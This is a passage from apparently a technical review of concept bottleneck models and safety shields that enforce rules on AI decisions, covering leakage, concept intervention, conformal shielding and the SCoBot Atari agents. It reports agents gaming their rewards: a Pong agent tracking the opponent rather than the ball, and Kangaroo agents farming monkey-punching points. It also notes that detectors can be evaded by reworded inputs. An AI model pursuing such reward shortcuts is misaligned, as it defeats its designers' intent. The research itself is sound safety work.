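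Leaked information affects a shield more if the shield uses the soft score. If there is no red light and the policy alone would go with probability 0.7, the probabilistic formula from the first section lowers that probability to 0.47 when "pedestrian" scores 0.62, and to 0.17 when it scores 0.91. Both scenes contain a pedestrian, but the car is nearly three times as likely to go in the first one because of brake lights, which are not part of the rule.

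A rule on the model's output can also work despite leakage if someone checks the label predictor over the whole range of scores. A program trying to prove that the car never goes when "pedestrian" is above 0.5 would find the counterexample at 0.62, which a check of only 0 and 1 would miss. Engineers could then repair the label predictor or put a threshold in front of it.

Leakage is most harmful to rules about what a model may base its decision on. Parisini and colleagues describe a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which these concepts don't cover. If the training data provides clues about this, the model can encode them in its value for tumour grade. Suppose a hospital requires that recommendations depend only on the listed concepts. An auditor who inspected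 the label predictor would find no other inputs and approve the model, even though its recommendations also depend on hidden information about the cancer's spread.

Benign leakage doesn't solve this problem, because it deliberately gives the output access to information outside the concepts. It may be compatible with a rule that the car must always stop for a pedestrian, if designers limit what the remainders can do, but not with a rule that the car may use only the named concepts. Enforcing that second rule requires hard concepts with few errors, a label predictor trained on true values, and no bypass. Given how much accuracy the non-leaky bird model lost, a manufacturer that wants such a rule should expect to need a much more complete set of concepts.

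## Does changing a concept change the decision as intended?

To find out whether a decision depends on a concept, an engineer has to overwrite the concept's value and see what the model does. Checking the concept's meaning, coverage and leakage does not show this. If the road is clear and the engineer sets "pedestrian" to "true", the output should change from "go" to "stop". Espinosa Zarlenga describes this overwriting, called intervention, as an operational test of whether a model uses its concepts correctly.

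Intervention can also enforce a rule. Suppose a second, more reliable detector finds a pedestrian that the driving network has missed. A program could set the network's own pedestrian variable to "true" and let the rest of the network compute the output. This protects the pedestrian only if the output changes as the rule assumes.

In most experiments, researchers replace predicted concept values with correct ones and measure how much the output improves on average. An improvement is good evidence that the output depends on the concepts, but it doesn't show that setting "pedestrian" to "true" stops the car in every scene.

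### The first results

In 2020, Koh and colleagues replaced the model's concept values for knee x-rays with the ones radiologists had recorded. Correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the typical error from more than 0.4 grades to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3.

The independently trained model had the lowest error when all ten concepts were corrected, although it had done slightly worse than the others before any correction. Its label predictor had learned from true concept values, which are what it receives after a correction.

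One jointly trained model got slightly worse when Koh and colleagues corrected its concept values. They had deliberately given the concept loss a weight of only 0.01, and the model's internal values did not match the true concepts well. In another test, corrections helped less when the researchers replaced the label predictor with a simple weighted sum, even though task and concept accuracy before correction were similar. They conclude that these two accuracies are not enough to predict how a model will respond to corrections, so engineers have to measure that response.

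Even setting a concept to "true" can be awkward. In the bird models with sequential or joint training, the label predictor receives raw scores, which have no natural value for "true". Corrections therefore used the 95th percentile of the scores seen in training for "true" and the 5th percentile for "false". Corrections worked better in a joint model that used probabilities, but without any correction its error was 22.4%, compared with 19.9% for the joint model that used raw scores.

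Concepts found after training are harder still to overwrite. Koh and colleagues point out that even if a combination of neurons predicts a concept well, it is unclear how to modify the activations so that only that concept changes.

### Which concepts to correct first

Checking all 112 concepts for every photograph is tedious. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shin, Jo and colleagues, 2023) compares several ways of choosing which concepts to correct first. One is to start with the concepts the model is least sure about, whose probabilities are closest to 0.5. On bird photographs, correcting 12 concepts in this order halved the error, while a random order required 43.

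Another method estimates how much each correction would change the output. For a concept with probability p, it computes how far the output would move if the concept were true and if it were false, then weights the two results by p and 1 − p. On SkinCon, a set of skin images with medical concepts, this method worked best, though its advantage over a random order was smaller there. It needs 2k + 2 runs of the label predictor for k concepts, or 226 for the bird dataset, which would normally cost much less than an expert's time.

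Neither method is designed to find the mistakes that matter most for a safety rule. If a pedestrian is in the road but the network gives that concept a score of 0.02, the network looks almost certain that no one is there, so the first method checks the concept late. The second method multiplies the effect of finding a pedestrian by 0.02, which makes it small. Engineers who want to enforce a rule should first check the variables in that rule, however confident the network is.

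Shin and colleagues also found that correcting concepts on SkinCon raised the average error under every training regime except independent training. They suspect that the concepts were too limited and that the models had relied on information leaked into the concept values, which correction removes.

In work on birds, researchers often set a concept to "false" when the photograph doesn't show the relevant body part. Shin and colleagues tested this on images for which the model had already predicted every concept correctly, so interventions should have changed nothing. Instead, the error rose to more than seven times its original level. "False" is the wrong value because a black tern still has black wings when they are out of view. A program that sets "pedestrian" to "false" whenever nobody is visible in the camera image would make the same mistake when a pedestrian is behind a parked van.

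Even an accurate correction can cause the model to make a wrong prediction. In the training data, researchers often label every bird of a species with the concept values most common for that species. Most black terns have black underparts, but some have white ones. If someone correctly changes the value to "white" for one of these birds, the model may predict the wrong species, whereas entering "black" would give the right one.

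### Training a model to accept corrections

*Learning to Receive Help* (Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2023) attributes these uneven results to the training objective. Ordinary training doesn't include corrections, so the objective doesn't reward a model for responding well to them.

Their model, IntCEM, is trained on simulated corrections. At each training step, a program gives some concepts their true values and then corrects T more, one at a time. The loss includes the output error before and after these T corrections, and multiplies the later error by γᵀ, where γ is at least 1. If γ is 1.1 and T is 10, the later error counts about 2.6 times as much. IntCEM also learns to choose which concept to have corrected next, by imitating a program that has the right answer and always picks the most helpful correction. It did much better than the comparison models when given corrections, and remained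 competitive without them.

A simpler method is to add the extra loss described under benign leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga found that some leaky models trained with 22 bird concepts gained almost nothing from corrections. Giving this loss a large weight made these models respond to corrections, including a hybrid model with a large bypass. In a concept embedding model, the loss added only about 10% to the training time.

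### Leakage poisoning

Corrections are most valuable when an image, such as a noisy x-ray, is hard for the network to read but a person can still understand it. In their 2025 work on distribution shift, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues added black and white specks to test images, changing up to 10% of the pixel values, and then corrected the concepts. The table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 images each model classified correctly with every concept corrected.

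| Model | Normal images | Noisy images |
|---|---|---|
| Standard bottleneck | 89.31 | 89.31 |
| Concept embeddings | 90.58 | 75.26 |

The standard bottleneck gets the same score on both because its label predictor receives only the concept values. Once all of these are overwritten, the image no longer affects the output, so a noisy copy of a photograph gives the same answer as a clean one.

With concept embeddings, setting a concept's probability p to 1 leaves only the list of numbers c⁺(x), but the network still computes that list from the image, so noise from the image remains. Suppose the list for "pedestrian present" is (5, 2) in clear weather and (1, −6) in fog, and the car stops if the two numbers add up to more than 3. With p set to 1 in both cases, the car stops in clear weather, where the total is 7, but keeps going in fog, where the total is −5.

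Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this problem *leakage poisoning*. Information that bypasses the concepts becomes misleading on unfamiliar inputs and undermines corrections. The problem comes from the same design that lets these models stay accurate when concepts are missing. The researchers propose a minimum standard called *bounded intervenability*. After someone corrects a set of concepts, the model should be at least as accurate as the best classifier that knows only those concepts.

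Noise continues to affect a standard bottleneck's output until every concept is set to its true value. With only some of the concepts corrected on CIFAR-10, it scored 86.55% on normal images and 71.98% on noisy ones. A rule that overwrites a single variable leaves all the others as the network computed them, including the effect of noise.

### How MixCEM limits the bypass

The researchers' solution, MixCEM, divides each embedding into a fixed part, which is the same for every image, and a residual, which depends on the image:

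c⁺(x) = c̄⁺ + (1 − H(p)) · r⁺(x)

Here c̄⁺ is the fixed part for "present", r⁺(x) is the residual, and H(p) is the entropy in bits of the concept's predicted probability. The embedding for "absent" has the same form. At a probability of 0.99, the entropy is 0.08, so 92% of the residual gets through. At 0.8, 28% does, and at 0.5, none does. The researchers had observed that concept predictions are less certain on noisy images, so this gate tends to close when the residual is least reliable.

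MixCEM's training also prepares the label predictor to work without residuals. One loss measures the output error when the model uses only the fixed parts and the true concept values. Training also removes residuals at random and gives each concept its true value with probability 0.25. After training, a calibration step adjusts the probabilities to better reflect the model's uncertainty.

MixCEM reduces leakage poisoning but does not remove it, since accuracy after full correction is still lower on noisy images than on normal ones. On the animal dataset with a tenth of its concepts, full correction raised MixCEM's accuracy on noisy images from 16.71% to 83.74%, compared with 98.00% on normal images. On photographs of celebrities, accuracy after full correction was 62.53% for noisy images and 69.15% for normal ones.

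The gate relies on the network's uncertainty, so if a network confidently misreads an unfamiliar scene, most of the residual still gets through. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues add that when a shift makes a concept unreadable even to an expert, nobody can correct it, and the model may fail to block the poisoned information.

### When a true correction does harm

Correcting only some of the concepts can cause trouble on perfectly ordinary images. Take a scene with a pedestrian and no red light, and a network that makes two mistakes:

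| Step | Pedestrian | Red light | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network's own reading | False | True | Stop |
| After correcting "red light" | False | False | Go |
| After correcting both | True | False | Stop |

The two mistakes cancel out, so correcting only one of them sends the car toward the pedestrian. This happens even though the bottleneck has no leakage and applies the traffic rule exactly.

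Verghese and colleagues study such failures. They define the *intervention harm* of correcting a set of concepts S as

η(S) = R_S − R_∅

R_S is the average output loss after setting the concepts in S to their true values and leaving any bypass unchanged. R_∅ is the average loss with no corrections. A correction is harmful if η(S) is above zero. *Endpoint harm* is the harm that remains after correcting every named concept, and *partial harm* is the harm from correcting only some of them. Because R_S and R_∅ are averages, a correction that counts as safe can still turn a right answer into a wrong one in some scenes.

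Their main theorem shows that a model can satisfy one of the two conditions for benign leakage, localisation, exactly and come arbitrarily close to satisfying the other, sufficiency, yet a true correction can still do arbitrarily large harm.

The proof uses a model with one named concept C and one missing factor U, each 0 or 1. The correct output is Y = C + bU, and we can take b = 10. The bypass stores Z instead of U, where Z is 0 if U equals the *predicted* value of C and 1 if it differs. The label predictor recovers U by comparing Z with the concept value it receives.

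Suppose that C is 1 and U is 0, so the correct output is 1, but the model misreads C as 0:

| | Value of C | Z | Recovered U | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the correction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After the correction | 1 | 0 | 1 | 11 |

Before the correction, the label predictor recovers U correctly because it compares Z with the same wrong value of C that the model used to compute Z. The correction changes C but not Z, so the comparison now gives the wrong U. The output error rises from 1 to 10, and the squared error from 1 to 100.

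If the model misreads C with probability p, the average squared error rises from p to b²p. With a 1% error rate and b = 10, it rises from 0.01 to 1, although the shortfall in sufficiency is only 0.08 bits. Even if a smaller p reduces that shortfall, a large enough b can make the error arbitrarily large.

This model is contrived, and the correction turns its small errors into large ones without changing how often it is wrong. The harm can be unlimited only if the output can be wrong by an unlimited amount, which is impossible when the output is "stop" or "go". Still, the theorem shows that the two conditions don't guarantee that corrections are safe, because they describe what the representation contains, and harm also depends on how the label predictor combines its inputs.

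### Penalising each harmful step

Verghese and colleagues compare two additional training losses. The *endpoint loss* is the output loss after all named concepts receive their true values, the same loss that Espinosa Zarlenga used to make leaky models respond to corrections. It doesn't measure what happens along the way. The *monotonic loss* penalises any single correction that makes the output worse:

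L_mono = average of max(0, ℓ(S ∪ {i}) − ℓ(S))

Here ℓ(S) is the loss on one training example after correcting the concepts in S, and i is the next concept to correct. Suppose the loss starts at 0.9 and is 0.5, 0.7 and 0.2 after the first, second and third corrections. The endpoint loss is 0.2. The monotonic loss adds a penalty of 0.2 for the second correction and nothing for the other two.

With many concepts, there are too many possible steps to check, so the training program samples them at random. It uses the monotonic loss to adjust the bypass and the label predictor but not the concept predictions, because the model could otherwise reduce the penalty by predicting its concepts less accurately.

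The researchers first used artificial data with five named concepts, which let them test all 32 combinations of corrections and all 120 orders of making them. Without either loss, 84% of the orders passed through a harmful state. Harm after full correction was greater when the output depended more on unnamed concepts. The endpoint loss removed that harm on average but left harm after partial correction. The monotonic loss alone was less effective at reducing harm after full correction.

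They then tested their hybrid bird models, each with 50 named concepts, by correcting the concepts in the same 512 random orders. Without the endpoint or monotonic loss, correcting all 50 concepts raised the average output loss by 0.0198. With the endpoint loss, correcting them lowered the output loss by 0.0019. The table shows the effect of adding the monotonic loss.

| Measure | Endpoint loss only | Both losses |
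|---|---|---|
| Orders that pass through a harmful state | 91.2% | 51.4% |
| Mean maximum partial harm | 0.0054 | 0.0004 |
| Birds identified correctly | 78.21% | 78.11% |
| Squared error of the concepts | 0.1558 | 0.1461 |

Models trained with neither loss identified 77.94% of the birds, so the improvement did not reduce accuracy on the task. But their concept error, 0.1410, was lower than with either kind of additional training.

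The 91.2% figure needs care because an order counts as harmful if the average loss exceeds its starting value at any point, however slightly. The mean maximum harm was small even with the endpoint loss alone, but an average over thousands of photographs can hide large effects on a few. Even with both losses, about half of the orders passed through a harmful state. Verghese and colleagues also note that they sampled the orders at random, while people would choose which concepts to correct.

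### Overwriting a variable or blocking an action

A program that writes "pedestrian: true" into a network corrects only one concept, so high accuracy after full correction is weak evidence that the car will stop. The monotonic loss is more relevant, but it only makes harmful steps less common on average. No training can remove the harm in the example with two cancelling mistakes without breaking the traffic rule, because the rule requires the car to go when both variables are false.

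Engineers should instead test the exact change that the program will make. They can collect scenes with a pedestrian that the network misses, including scenes at night and in fog. In each scene, they write "true" into the variable, leave everything else as the network computed it, and count how often the output becomes "stop". If the label predictor is simple enough, a program can also check every combination of the other concepts and every permitted value of the bypass.

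They can also restrict which changes the program may make. The traffic rule requires a stop whenever "pedestrian" is true, whatever the other variable is, so writing "true" cannot cause a collision if the label predictor follows the rule. Writing "false" can cause one, as the correction of "red light" showed. An enforcement program for this rule should therefore be able to add hazards but not remove them.

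Blocking the final action is simpler. A shield that receives the same report from the second detector removes "go", and the car stops. Both methods fail if the detector misses the pedestrian, but overwriting can also fail because of the label predictor, the bypass or mistakes in other concepts. When a rule names the forbidden action, as the traffic rule does, engineers should block that action directly.

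Overwriting is more useful when people know the right concept value but not the right output. A radiologist may see a bone spur that the model missed but not know exactly how much it should change the arthritis grade. A car that has to steer around someone needs a new path, and a rule that only forbids "go" cannot supply one. The program can overwrite the concept, let the network propose a path, and have a shield check it. If the proposed path doesn't reflect the correction, the shield can still stop the car.

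The same distinction applies to language models. When the conditions of a GAVEL rule are met, withholding the answer works regardless of how the model would have responded, but if the system changes the model's activations instead, someone has to test how that affects the text.

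## How much of a guarantee survives errors in reading the concepts?

Blocking an action avoids the side effects of overwriting a concept, but it works only when the shield receives the right values. Engineers can rarely guarantee that a detector is always right, but they can often measure its error rate, and even small error rates add up quickly.

Suppose a rule has five variables and the extractor gets each one wrong in 1% of decisions, independently of the others. It gets all five right with probability 0.99⁵, or 95.1%, so at least one is wrong in 4.9% of decisions. Over 100 independent decisions, the probability of at least one wrong variable is 1 − 0.951¹⁰⁰, or 99.3%. A car that makes ten decisions a second would make 100 in ten seconds.

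Assuming that the variables' errors are independent of each other makes little difference here. Some variable would be wrong in 1% of decisions if the errors always coincided, and in 5% if they never did. Assuming that errors are independent from one decision to the next matters far more, and is often unrealistic. A detector that misses a pedestrian in dark clothes will probably miss the same pedestrian in the next video frame. Errors then occur on fewer occasions but last longer, and the car can't rely on the next frame to correct them.

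### Errors that break the rule

As with the traffic rule, only some errors let a forbidden action through. Take an email assistant with the rule

(personal information ∧ ¬authorised) ⇒ do not send

where "authorised" means that the recipient may receive such information. A forbidden message goes out if the extractor misses the personal information or wrongly reports "authorised". The opposite errors only hold back a harmless message.

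Even the dangerous errors matter only in some situations. Suppose one message in ten contains personal information and has an unauthorised recipient, and each variable is wrong 1% of the time, independently. At least one variable is wrong for 1.99% of messages, but only about 0.2% of all messages are forbidden ones that the rule fails to block. Over 100 messages, the probability of at least one such failure is 18%, compared with 87% for at least one error of any kind.

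### Conformal shielding

Hunt and colleagues' proof allows for perception errors up to a fixed margin ε. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) instead has the extractor output a set of states, designed to contain the true state with a probability the engineer chooses. The shield allows an action only if it is safe for every state in the set.

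The sets come from *conformal prediction*, a statistical method. Engineers collect images not used in training and record the true state for each one. They compute a score for each image, such as 1 minus the probability the network gave the true state. With 99 images and a target of 95%, the 95th smallest score becomes the cutoff. For a new image, the set contains every state whose score is no higher than the cutoff. If the new image comes from the same distribution as the others, its set contains the true state with probability at least 95%, however inaccurate the network is.

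Suppose the cutoff is 0.9, so a state needs a probability of at least 0.1 to enter the set. For one image, the traffic network gives 0.80 to "neither", 0.15 to "pedestrian only", 0.04 to "red light only" and 0.01 to "both". The set contains "neither" and "pedestrian only". The shield blocks "go" because it is unsafe in the "pedestrian only" state. A shield that used only the most probable state would have allowed "go".

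The 95% is an average over all images. If only 2% of them contain a pedestrian, the sets could miss every pedestrian and still meet the target. Engineers can calibrate separately on images with pedestrians, but then they need enough of those images.

Rules that use many concepts need larger sets for each one. *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) builds one set for each concept and combines them. The permitted error rates add up, so covering five concepts together with 95% probability requires 99% coverage for each. The 21 concepts in the BDD-OIA driving data would each need about 99.8%. At such levels, many sets will contain both "true" and "false" and so give the shield no information about those concepts.

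The method uses the rules to shrink the sets. It builds a set of possible outputs alongside the set of concept combinations, then removes the combinations that fit none of the outputs and the outputs that fit none of the combinations. If the rules are correct and each original set misses the truth at most 5% of the time, both revised sets contain the truth at least 90% of the time. But the revision can remove a hazard. If the concept set is "neither" or "pedestrian only" and the output set is "go", it removes "pedestrian only", which doesn't fit "go". A shield should therefore use the concept set from before the revision, which has the stronger guarantee.

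### Risk over many steps

A small risk at each step also adds up when perception is perfect. Scarbro and colleagues first build a shield for that case. For each state and action, a program computes the lowest probability of reaching an unsafe state within a set number of steps, assuming the best possible choices afterwards. The shield allows the action if this probability is at most λ. Scarbro and colleagues prove that a system that starts in a safe state and always has an allowed action satisfies

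P(unsafe within n steps) ≤ 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ

With λ = 0.001 and n = 1,000, the bound is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. A limit of one in a thousand per action therefore guarantees very little over a thousand actions. Keeping the bound below 1% requires λ to be about 0.00001. The true risk may be much lower, but the researchers construct a system that reaches the bound exactly, so no better bound holds for every system. Looking further ahead when building the shield doesn't improve the bound, though it may help in a particular system.

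Earlier shields compared each action with the safest one available. They always allowed at least one action, but even the safest action may be very dangerous. Applying the same limit to every action makes the bound possible but creates *stuck states*, in which the shield allows no action.

With imperfect perception, the system can get stuck even when a safe action exists. Suppose an aircraft is near the left edge of a taxiway, and the prediction set includes both "pointing left" and "pointing right". The aircraft has to steer right if it is pointing left, but that would turn it too far if it is already pointing right. No action is safe in both cases, so the shield blocks every action. An aircraft on the ground can stop and take another reading or call a human operator, but stopping is much less safe for a car on a motorway.

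Scarbro and colleagues have no equivalent theorem for imperfect perception. One obstacle is that the calibration images come from a system without the shield, and the shield changes which states the system visits. Suppose the prediction sets are right 99% of the time near the centre line and 80% of the time near the edge. If 90% of the calibration images come from near the centre and the rest from near the edge, the sets are right about 97% of the time overall. If the shielded aircraft spends half its time near the edge, that figure falls to 89.5%, although the network hasn't changed. They suggest collecting new data with the shield running, recalibrating and repeating, but leave open whether this would restore the guarantee.

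### The taxiing experiment

The shield was tested in a simulation where a small wheeled robot stands in for an aircraft following the centre line of a taxiway. A network classifies each camera image into one of five positions across the taxiway and one of three headings, which gives 15 states. The robot can go straight, left or right, but 10% of the time it does something other than the chosen action. It fails if it leaves the taxiway or turns too far.

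Higher coverage reduced failures but produced larger sets, and the robot got stuck more often. At 95% coverage, the conformal shield did better overall than a shield that used only the network's single best guess. At 99% and 99.5%, the robot got stuck so often that it completed fewer runs. The tests also used high risk limits, with λ between 0.1 and 0.3. Even with perfect perception, the theorem's upper bound on the probability of failure within 20 steps would be 88% for λ = 0.1.

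Scarbro and Mangal later tested the same kind of shield in runs of 20 steps. At 95% coverage, no run got stuck, but 75% failed. At 99.5% coverage, only 12.5% failed, but 85.5% got stuck and 2% reached the end.

### Error rates for each state

A conformal set is based on one image and leaves out earlier observations. It also doesn't show which states in the set are more likely. Scarbro and Mangal's own method uses both earlier observations and the likelihood of each state. It starts from the probability of each reading in each true state, which they estimate from labeled data.

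Because the data are limited, the method uses a confidence interval for each of these probabilities. If a detector misses 10 of 1,000 labeled pedestrians, the 95% interval for its miss rate runs from 0.48% to 1.83%. If it misses 1 of 100, the measured rate is the same, but the interval runs from 0.03% to 5.4%. All the intervals must be correct at once, so their permitted error rates also add up. With 16 states and 16 possible readings, there are 256 intervals, and 95% confidence that all of them are correct requires about 99.98% confidence in each.

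While the system runs, a program tracks its *belief*, the probability of each state given all the actions and readings so far. Because the error rates are intervals, many beliefs are possible, so the program keeps a set that contains them all. It allows an action only if the action is safe with probability at least β under every belief in the set.

One of their numerical examples fits the traffic rule. Suppose the probability that the road is clear lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The reading "clear" has a probability of 0.7 to 0.9 when the road is clear, and 0.2 to 0.4 when a pedestrian is there. After one such reading, the lowest possible probability of a clear road is

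0.4 × 0.7 / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.54

and the highest is 0.87. With β = 0.6, the shield blocks "go". A method that used the middle of each interval would get 0.73 and allow it. If the scene stays the same and a second reading also says "clear", the lowest value rises to 0.67, and the shield lets the car go.

This gain from a second reading assumes that errors depend only on the state. If the states are just "clear" and "pedestrian", the calculation counts ten readings of the same poorly lit pedestrian as ten independent pieces of evidence. To avoid this, engineers would have to include conditions such as darkness in the state, which means more states, and labeled images for each.

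When a shield or a retrained controller shifts the distribution of states the system visits, the error rates within each state stay the same, so the method's intervals remain valid. A dirty lens or a new camera changes the error rates, and the guarantee then holds only if the new rates still lie inside the intervals. Collecting more data narrows the intervals, which leaves less room for such changes.

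If the intervals are right, the system stays safe for H steps with probability at least (βγ)ᴴ, where γ is the lowest probability that an action allowed in the true state keeps the system safe. In all four of Scarbro and Mangal's test tasks, γ was 1, so with β = 0.95 the guarantee for 20 steps was 0.95²⁰, or 36%. In one set of taxiing runs at that threshold, 66% avoided failure. Guaranteeing 99% over 20 steps would require a β of about 0.9995, and the system would probably get stuck far more often.

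### Results on four tasks

The four tasks were taxiing, crossing a grid with obstacles, balancing a pole on a cart, and crossing a grid without running out of fuel. The table shows the percentages of runs that failed, got stuck, and ended safely, in that order, with each method at the setting where it failed least often. The sampled version tracks up to 500 possible beliefs instead of a set that contains them all, so it loses the guarantee. The last method tracks one belief and treats the measured error rates as exact.

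| Task | States, readings | Interval method | Sampled version | Single belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing | 16, 16 | 25.5 / 21.5 / 53 | 26.5 / 26.5 / 47 | 35.5 / 15.5 / 49 |
| Obstacles | 50, 3 | 5.5 / 80.5 / 14 | 8.5 / 86 / 5.5 | 16 / 52.5 / 31.5 |
| Pole | 82, 82 | Not practical | 0.5 / 0 / 99.5 | 1.5 / 0 / 98.5 |
| Fuel | 344, 29 | Not practical | 0 / 100 / 0 | 0 / 84 / 16 |

The interval method had the fewest failures of the three on both tasks where it could run. On the obstacle task, this was mostly because it got stuck, and the single-belief method safely completed more than twice as many runs. The taxiing failures also show how much a shield depends on the sensor, since it can discount an unreliable reading but can't supply information that the camera never captured.

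The full method solves many optimisation problems at every step. On the taxiing task, each decision took 83 milliseconds on average, compared with about 9 microseconds when using a single belief. On the pole and fuel tasks, the full method was too slow to use. Even the sampled version took 384 milliseconds per decision on the fuel task, which is a long time for a moving car. These tasks are also much smaller than driving on a street, where the state would have to describe every nearby person and vehicle.

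Simpler shields sometimes did better than shields that track past readings. In the fuel task, when a shield used only the current reading and a lower threshold, 97% of runs ended safely, 3% failed and none got stuck. In the pole task, the readings nearly identified the state, so tracking past readings added little.

The researchers also compared the interval and conformal shields on the same simulated taxiing images, assuming no distribution shift. At its lowest-failure setting, the interval shield failed in 32% of runs and finished safely in 22%. The conformal shield failed less often, in 12.5% of runs, but finished safely in only 2%.

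### Declining to answer

When a system doesn't have to act at once, it can abstain and ask a person. *Classification with Conceptual Safeguards* (Joren, Marx and Ustun, 2024) adds this option to an independently trained concept bottleneck model. The safeguard carries uncertainty about the concepts through to the output and gives no answer when the result is too uncertain.

For a label predictor f and m concepts with predicted probabilities p, the probability of a positive output is

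f(p) = Σ f(c) · P(c)

where the sum runs over all 2ᵐ combinations c of true and false values, and P(c) is the probability of each combination if the concepts are independent given the image. Suppose the traffic network gives "pedestrian" a probability of 0.2 and "red light" 0.1. Rounding both to "false" would give a confident "go". The sum gives "stop" a probability of 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28. If the safeguard answers only when the probability is below 0.1 or above 0.9, it gives no answer here.

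With a threshold τ of 0.1, at least 90% of the answers are correct, provided the output probabilities are *calibrated*. This means, for example, that 90% of the cases given a probability of 0.9 are positive. The calculation also assumes that the image contains no information about the output beyond what is in the concepts. The 90% target applies to all answers together, so a safety rule needs a stricter limit on the dangerous kind of error.

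Joren and colleagues also let people confirm concepts in cases that received no answer. A program picks the concepts whose confirmation is expected to change the output probability most. The table shows the percentage of images that received an answer at τ = 0.1, with a 20% budget for human checks.

| Task | Standard bottleneck | Safeguard | Safeguard with human checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising warblers | 74.0 | 87.3 | 100 |
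| Recognising flycatchers | 44.2 | 36.5 | 100 |
| Detecting melanoma | 0 | 14.3 | 72.9 |
| Detecting skin cancer | 0 | 36.6 | 39.0 |

Passing on the uncertainty helped in three of the four tasks, but it led the safeguard to answer fewer questions about flycatchers. An ordinary network without concepts answered 82.7% of those, more than the safeguard did, but none of the skin questions at this threshold. Human checks helped most with flycatchers and melanoma. They suit an email assistant that can ask its user whether a message contains personal information, but a car can't wait for someone to confirm that there is a pedestrian ahead.

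The safeguard shares a weakness with MixCEM's gate. If the network confidently misses a pedestrian and sees no red light, the car gets a confident "go". *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) describes a partial remedy that compares the predicted concepts with a typical profile for each class. If the concepts are far from every profile, the conformal set of classes is empty and the model gives no answer. This can reject unfamiliar images, but it won't catch a missed pedestrian on an otherwise ordinary road.

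### Labels for the true state

All these methods need examples labeled with the true state. In a simulation, these labels take almost no effort. Scarbro and colleagues collected 5,500 images and recorded the robot's exact position and heading with each one. But people have to label images from real roads by hand. To show with 95% confidence that a detector misses fewer than one pedestrian in 1,000, engineers need to test it on about 3,000 labeled pedestrians without a single miss. If one image in a hundred contains a pedestrian, they would have to search roughly 300,000 images to find that many. Showing the same for night driving alone would take about 300,000 more.

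Calibration with concept labels also gives some protection against reasoning shortcuts. A network that has swapped "pedestrian" and "red light" gives the true state a very low probability in scenes with only one of the two. If such scenes are common enough, the conformal sets grow until they include almost everything, and the shield blocks "go" nearly all the time, which keeps the car safe but makes it useless. However, Bortolotti and colleagues note that labels for the full set of concepts are seldom available, and Joren and colleagues add that datasets with concept labels often have gaps.

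A concept such as "making a threat" is harder still, because the label is a judgment. If careful annotators disagree about 5% of messages, a test against their labels can't establish an error rate of 1%. Someone who wants to send a threat can also reword it until the detector misses it, so the messages it receives in use won't resemble the calibration data. GAVEL's false-positive rate ranged from 0% to about 9% across datasets, even though no one was trying to cause false alarms. After the thresholds were set, about 100 examples of violations remained for testing each rule. Even if GAVEL caught all 100, its true miss rate could still be 3.6%.

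A company can still enforce a rule about threats, but it can't give a reliable probability that the rule will hold. If a person reviews the messages that the detector scores as uncertain, fewer decisions depend on the detector alone, and the person's answers provide new labels. Those labels cover only the uncertain messages, so to learn about threats that the detector confidently missed, the company also has to pay people to read a random sample of the messages the detector let through.

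## How learned concepts and hand-built extraction compare

Few researchers have tried both kinds of extraction on the same task. The most direct evidence comes from Atari games. The game's memory holds the exact position of every object, so researchers can give an agent perfect symbols first and then replace them with learned ones.

### Agents that play from a list of objects

In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues present Successive Concept Bottleneck agents, or SCoBots, which choose each action in three steps:

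1. An object extractor lists the objects on the screen with properties such as type, position and size. In the experiments, a program read this list from the game's memory.
2. A fixed set of functions computes relations between the objects, such as distance and speed.
3. A small neural network learns to choose an action from these values. After training, a program converts the network into a decision tree that people can read.

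For example, the decision tree for Skiing steers right when the horizontal distance from the player to the left flag is more than 15 pixels. Because no connection bypasses the concepts, the action depends only on them.

The table compares SCoBots with an ordinary deep agent that sees the screen. For the guided version, the researchers removed concepts they considered irrelevant and, in some games, added rewards. Higher scores are better, and all figures are averages over three training runs.

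| Game | Deep agent | SCoBot | Guided SCoBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 2,127 | 5,080 | 5,043 |
| Bowling | 102.2 | 106.6 | 137.4 |
| Boxing | 90.3 | 97.1 | 69.0 |
| Freeway | 33.6 | 32.8 | 32.9 |
| Kangaroo | 790 | 2,777 | 4,050 |
| Pong | 16.4 | 17.2 | 17.5 |
| Seaquest | 837 | 1,055 | 2,411 |
| Skiing | −23,004 | −23,004 | −6,530 |
| Tennis | −0.9 | 2.4 | 0.0 |

Without guidance, SCoBots beat the deep agent in seven games, though some of the differences are small. The guided version did clearly worse than the deep agent in Boxing, although Delfosse and colleagues conclude that SCoBots do at least as well as deep agents in every game. The deep agent's low scores depend on the version of the games. On an older version, it scored 10,433 in Asterix and 13,297 in Kangaroo. The results show that an agent can play well from symbols alone, but they don't show that symbols generally beat pixels.

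### What the decision tree revealed in Pong

In Pong, the player has to return a ball past an opponent's paddle. The decision tree showed that the SCoBot positioned its paddle based on the height of the opponent's paddle and largely ignored the ball. This worked because the game makes the opponent follow the ball, so the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle have a correlation of 99.6%.

The deep agent had a similar weakness. When Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible, both kinds of agent did no better than random play. The deep agent's weakness was harder to see because its importance maps, which highlight the parts of an image that affect a decision, marked both paddles and the ball, so the agent seemed to be relying on the right objects.

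Removing the opponent from the SCoBot's list of objects and retraining it fixed the agent, which then played well whether or not the opponent was visible. In effect, this enforced a rule about the agent's reasoning, that the opponent's position must not affect the action. The rule could be enforced this way because the agent had no other view of the screen.

The original SCoBot agent learned a shortcut even though all its symbols were accurate, so grounded variables don't guarantee that a policy uses them sensibly. In Kangaroo, agents learned another kind of unintended strategy. The player is supposed to climb to a captive child, but they stayed at the bottom and punched monkeys for points. An extra reward for moving toward the child corrected this.

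### Replacing the supplied objects with learned ones

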